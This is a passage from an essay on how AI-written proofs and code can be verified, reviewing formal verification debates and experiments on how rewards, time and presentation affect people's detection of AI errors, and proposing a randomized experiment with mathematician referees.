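The philosophers Tanswell and Berg argue that neither human checking nor computer verification can give a language model's proof proper mathematical justification. First Proof gives some support to their doubts about human checking, because the usual refereeing habits worked badly on the models' answers. But the mathematicians who checked OpenAI's unit distance proof also rewrote it, and now have a short argument that specialists can follow. That argument seems no less justified than if a mathematician had thought of it first.

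Whether computer verification can justify a proof depends on whether justification requires good reason to believe the theorem or requires somebody to understand why it is true. There is more reason to believe the Riemann proof than almost any refereed paper, because experts vetted the statement and several independently written kernels accepted the proof. That is enough for someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis to prove another theorem. The 17-million-line version did not meet the second requirement, but Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture may not meet it either, although people wrote it. The objection would therefore apply to any proof that nobody can follow, whether a person or a machine produced it.

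The mathematician David Bessis raises a different objection, that an unreadable formal proof adds correctness but no understanding. That describes the first version of the Riemann proof well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expected the proof to stand but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". He thought it would take years to distill the ideas.

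One reply is that AI can make a proof readable after it is written. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a post about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve some problems even approximately. The proof, like most of the company's papers, was hard to read even for experts. Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. The post asks why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

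The Riemann proof is a harder test. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it fully proves. This is quick progress, and it gives mathematicians specific things to work on, but so far the guide describes the route of the proof more than it explains why the proof works.

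Terence Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. For the Riemann hypothesis, an expert and a model worked for months to generate the proof, and verifying it took about a day. Digestion has barely begun. It also requires some of the checking that Lean had made unnecessary, because an AI-written explanation may not match the Lean proof, as Bastounis and colleagues warn. A mistake in the explanation would not cast doubt on the theorem, but a mathematician who learned the method from it could repeat the mistake in new work.

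## Experiments that change what people gain from checking AI output

AI tools were already improving when curl ended its bounty, so we can't tell exactly what effect the change in pay had. An experiment can isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to different rewards and keeping everything else the same. The economic model predicts that when the stakes are higher, people who can find errors but lacked an incentive to look will catch more of them, while people who can't find them may stop using the AI.

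### Mazes

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had mostly found that showing people an explanation of the answer didn't reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of thought. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

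The participants were 731 American crowdworkers, most of whom earned $4 for about 20 minutes. Each saw a series of mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze. Its suggestions were right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people were when working alone.

One of the five studies varied the reward, paying 114 people one cent for each correct answer on large mazes in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. Anyone with enough patience can trace a path through a maze, so this is what the model predicts for people who can check the answers but lack the incentive.

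Making the suggestion easier to check had a larger effect than raising pay. Half of these participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and a wrong route always went through a wall. On the scale of the statistical model, the drawn route reduced overreliance more than two and a half times as much as the fiftyfold increase in pay. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which are tedious to follow, helped no more than showing no route. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people tried that version.

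Vasconcelos and colleagues first tested explanations with questions about Wikipedia articles, but stopped early after seeing no large effect. The benefit of explanations may therefore depend on errors being as easy to see as a line through a maze wall, and few errors in a proof are that easy to see.

### Rewards for right answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles incorrectly. In the experiment on rewards, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance at a $20 prize for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

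With the rewards and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 percent without them. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. But the money may not explain the whole difference, because learning that the chatbot was wrong also gives people a reason to doubt its next answer.

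In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, frequent chatbot users solved 20 percent of the puzzles that the chatbot got wrong, but a 30-second time limit reduced this to 12 percent.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would almost always be wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the model's terms, the penalty raised their borne share.

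The stakes raised the share of right answers among people with AI by five to seven percentage points. The advice was no better, but people asked for it less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another), so at least part of the improvement came from using the AI less. This is close to what the model predicts for people who can't find the errors.

People with AI could have done better still by declining to answer. In the first experiment with stakes, they declined only 2 percent of the questions and got about 81 percent wrong. That works out to an average loss of 38 cents over six questions, while declining all six would have cost nothing. But they were almost twice as confident as people without AI.

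Their confidence suggests another obstacle to checking besides a lack of incentive or ability. Someone who is almost certain the output is right has little reason to check it, even if an error would have serious consequences and be easy to find.

### Bonuses that didn't help

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. They offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but it was a weak incentive, because a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth only 7.5 pence to a typical participant.

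The kinds of errors people missed give better evidence about their ability. They corrected 82 percent of typos such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though every screen showed those rules. They spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether their verdict was right or wrong. People who took longer over the whole task caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

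Extra work after finding an error discouraged people from reporting it. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value for every figure they rejected, and they let more errors through than those who only had to mark the figure wrong. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A code reviewer who has to explain or fix every fault has a similar reason to accept a doubtful line.

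A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested a much larger bonus. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate, drawn from a set of 280 on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Participants who rated at least six sentences and got 80 percent right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. This was within reach, since someone who is right two times in three would meet that standard on six sentences about one time in three. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, with or without help from the fact-checker.

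The table shows how often people were right without and with a reward. In the first three rows, the AI was wrong or nearly always wrong. In the last row, people saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected.

| Experiment | Reward | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents per right answer, a prize draw and feedback | 42% → 64% | 31% → 46% |
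| Marcoccia and colleagues, first experiment with stakes | Ten cents gained or lost per answer | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment with stakes | The same, with reminders | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Jain and colleagues | An extra hour's pay for 80% accuracy | 67% → 69% | 73% → 72% |

The reward helped most on the puzzles, where people without AI also improved a lot. They evidently had ability they weren't using. The fact-checkers improved little even without AI, so they were probably already doing about as well as they could in the time they were willing to spend. Before paying reviewers more, an employer could likewise test whether a bonus improves their work on problems that involve no AI.

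Jain and colleagues told everyone who had AI help that it could be misleading, and repeated the warning on the screen. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than people with no help on the sentences the AI got wrong. The bonus didn't change that. Showing people only search results and selected passages raised accuracy from 67 to 73 percent without making them rely too much on the AI, presumably because they could judge the evidence for themselves. But this help stopped making a difference as people gained practice.

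A badly designed bonus can also make people reject good advice. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants could accept an AI's recommendation or earn a bonus for solving the task themselves. Average reliance on the AI fell from 0.51 to 0.13, and from 0.73 to 0.30 on tasks where the AI was better than people. One participant admitted solving tasks alone "in order to receive the bonus" even when the recommendation was correct. Paying code reviewers for each fault they report could similarly produce many complaints about good code.

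### Programmers at work

No published experiment seems to have varied the reward for finding errors in AI-written code. METR's trials instead varied whether programmers could use AI. A few experiments with professionals have changed other parts of a review.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether people review code differently when they think a model wrote it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a language model. An eye tracker showed that reviewers looked at labeled passages for up to 60 percent longer when the code was complex, but the pattern of their eye movements was no more thorough. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the reviewers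 found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

Professionals sometimes check AI output without any extra reward. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial of a tool that drafts a patch in response to a reviewer's comment. Reviewers who saw these drafts took 5.5 percent longer because they felt responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as the author's code. When the tool showed the draft to the author and collapsed it for the reviewer, reviews took no longer than before. This change moved the first check to the author, but the trial did not measure missed errors.

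*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people and found that only a quarter thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. At some point, 99 percent had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Careful readers reported accepting buggy code less often. Reading may help, or better programmers may both read more and make fewer mistakes.

AI reviewers can find some of the bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on pull requests in which people had later confirmed a bug. The best one, running Claude Opus 5, found 80 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code and 64 percent of those that people had discovered only afterwards. The second figure matters more here because those bugs had got past whatever checks the projects used. But the test included only bugs that somebody eventually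 found. The AI also worked alone, and a human reviewer might have dismissed some of its correct comments.

### How far this applies to maintainers and referees

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Nine found the bias, and five of those used crowdworkers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The four that didn't find it all had experts doing tasks that suited their work. The review suggests that many participants had no incentive to check properly. That is plausible, but the experts also knew more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of incentive from that of ability.

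Maintainers and referees have the expertise that most of these participants lacked, and their reputations give them a reason to be careful, so they should do better than the crowdworkers. But their checks take much longer. A ten-cent bonus may persuade someone to think about a puzzle for another minute, but nobody knows whether a bonus would help a referee stay alert through pages of routine calculation.

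A larger difference is that everyone in these experiments had already agreed to spend time checking. Curl's volunteers have only a few hours a week, and many of them need more paid hours. We can therefore learn little from the experiments with bonuses for accuracy about what would happen if a project paid a volunteer to spend a day a week on reviews.

### An experiment with proofs

No published experiment seems to have varied the reward for checking AI-written proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) came close to testing whether an AI assistant helps graders. After the graders had judged several hundred proofs, the organizers began giving them summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini of possible problems in the proofs. The graders said this made them faster and better at finding errors, but the organizers hadn't randomly chosen who would get the summaries. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes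 another AI-assisted system for judging proofs. Because time and money were short, only one person judged each part of a submission, so there was no second verdict to show what that person had missed.

A better experiment would give mathematicians a mix of correct and wrong proofs in their own fields. The wrong ones should contain mistakes that models really made and that other experts have already confirmed, such as theorems attributed to papers that don't contain them. The correct ones could be proofs that also have a faithful Lean version. The instructions in *RMA* (2026) are a good template for the grading. Its mathematicians worked independently, didn't know which system had written each proof, and reported uncertainty instead of guessing.

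The organizers would then randomly assign each referee's pay and time. Half of the referees would get a flat fee, and the other half would get the same fee plus a large bonus for correct verdicts, with a deduction for each wrong one. Within each group, half would get half a day of paid time per proof and the rest would get two days. Half of all the referees could also get a list of suspected errors from an AI checker.

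If the bonus raised the detection rate in the same amount of time, weak incentives would be part of the problem. If two days worked much better than half a day, the main obstacle would be the amount of expert time that checking takes. If neither helped, these mathematicians probably couldn't find the remaining errors alone, and the results with the AI checker would show whether they could with its help. The experiment needs correct proofs because otherwise a referee could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

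The same design could test statement fidelity by pairing theorems with Lean statements that are slightly wrong. In a small study, *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), some participants formalized a problem incorrectly and then gave a correct proof of the wrong statement.

This experiment would be affordable. If referees now catch half of the wrong proofs, detecting a rise to 70 percent would take roughly 90 verdicts on wrong proofs with the bonus and 90 without it. Including an equal number of correct proofs brings the total to 360 verdicts, which would take about 450 expert-days. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $360,000 before bonuses, about 2.4 percent of the $15 million that the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed. The experiment would actually need somewhat more verdicts, because those by the same referee or on the same proof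 aren't independent.
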